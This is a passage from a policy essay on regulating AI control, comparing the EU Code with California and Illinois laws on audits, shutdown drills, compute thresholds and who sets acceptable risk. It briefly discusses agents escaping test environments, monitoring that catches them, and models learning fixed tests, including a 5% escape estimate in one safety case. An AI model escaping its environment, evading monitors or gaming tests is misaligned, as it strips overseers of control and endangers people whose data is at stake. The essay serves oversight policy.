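The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, faced the same problem in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024. It recommended guidelines for auditors and more research on testing, but also wanted agencies to require independent evaluations of high-risk AI where needed. The NTIA therefore did not think audits had to wait for complete standards. It was probably right, since auditors find out which criteria are missing by trying to do audits. The report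 was not binding, and Illinois adopted the first state requirement more than two years later.

Early standards can also become outdated as the technology changes. California and Illinois define an advanced model by 10^26 computing operations. If a company learns to build an equally dangerous model with half as much computing, that model may fall outside both laws. A detailed rule about stop buttons could become obsolete even sooner, once agents run on thousands of machines at once.

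Lawmakers can reduce this danger by having an agency set the numbers and revise them regularly, as SB 813 requires for its criteria. Developers can revise their own rules more easily, but that is not always an advantage. Zhu found that three-quarters of the changes companies made to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

Fixed standards also encourage box-ticking. If the official drill tests the stop button on a quiet system, the developer has a reason to make it work there, but not necessarily on a busy one. Unannounced drills and varied test conditions would help. Letting developers choose how to show that their systems are safe would not solve the problem. The people who prepared the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft could make their own argument, and they still treated it largely as paperwork.

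The burden on small developers is easier to deal with. SB 315 requires audits only of companies with revenue above $500 million, and the EU Code lets smaller companies provide less detail in their model reports. But a small company can also build a dangerous agent. It would be better to tie the basic control requirements to what an agent can do, and excuse small companies from some of the paperwork.

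### The case for fixing them

Without an outside standard, a developer chooses the tests for its own systems and judges the results. Even an honest developer may choose tests it expects to pass. MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, reports that policymakers increasingly dislike this arrangement now that AI companies have been surprised by their own agents.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about automated research without having an official standard to apply, as defenders of the current arrangement can point out. Expert criticism can expose a weak argument, but Anthropic was free to keep its conclusion, and the public had no agreed criterion for deciding who was right.

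Readers also cannot compare companies that measure different things. One developer may report how often its agents leave the test environment, and another how often monitoring catches them. A common form, like the one the OECD introduced for the Hiroshima Process, solves part of this problem because developers answer the same questions, but their numbers are comparable only if they also run the same tests. A few shared tests would be more useful to customers than more general questions. An outsider would need to change the tests from time to time so that models cannot learn them.

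The lack of an agreed threshold for failure is harder to fix. Outsiders still do not know which risk rating would make Anthropic stop, or whether OpenAI changed its standard for release between withholding GPT-6.1 and releasing GPT-6.2.

One option is to let courts decide what was reasonable after something goes wrong. They have done so for other new technologies, and they can consider facts that no rule-maker anticipated. This may be good enough for a delivery of forty laptops, but it works poorly for a leak of payment data or a catastrophe, because the people harmed needed the standard to be in place beforehand.

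### Binding processes with open risk levels

The EU has chosen a middle position. A developer that follows the Code must assess the risk of losing control, define and justify measurable criteria, and hold back a model that fails them, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. This avoids writing a bad number into law. The Code also requires far more work from a careless developer than SB 53 does, because publishing a threshold is not enough.

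Methods for measuring risk are still immature, which is a good reason to leave the acceptable level of risk out of the law for now but a weak reason to let the developer choose it. Even if better tests led everyone to accept the 5% estimate in the coding agent's safety case, the customers whose payment data is at risk might still find 5% far too high. Because the acceptable level affects people outside the company, a public body should at least be able to reject the company's choice.

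The Commission has that power in principle, since following the Code does not prove compliance with the Act. The value of the middle position depends on whether the Commission uses that power. If the AI Office accepts any criteria that come with a well-presented justification, European developers will in practice assess themselves, as developers in California do, but with more documentation.

If the office instead rejected Developer B's 5% limit on escapes and published its reasons, other developers would learn that 5% was too much for that kind of system. A later case might concern 2%, or a different test. After several decisions, developers and auditors would have usable criteria, based on real models and open to revision. This would be slow, and the first decisions would probably contain mistakes. The office would also have to publish more than the Code requires developers to publish,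 because a decision that only one company can read does not set a standard for the others.

Regulators could set some minimum rules now, without waiting for this process. These would cover notifying victims, monitoring agents that can reach outside systems, and running regular shutdown drills with published results. A developer that could not meet them would have to limit what its agents can do until it could.
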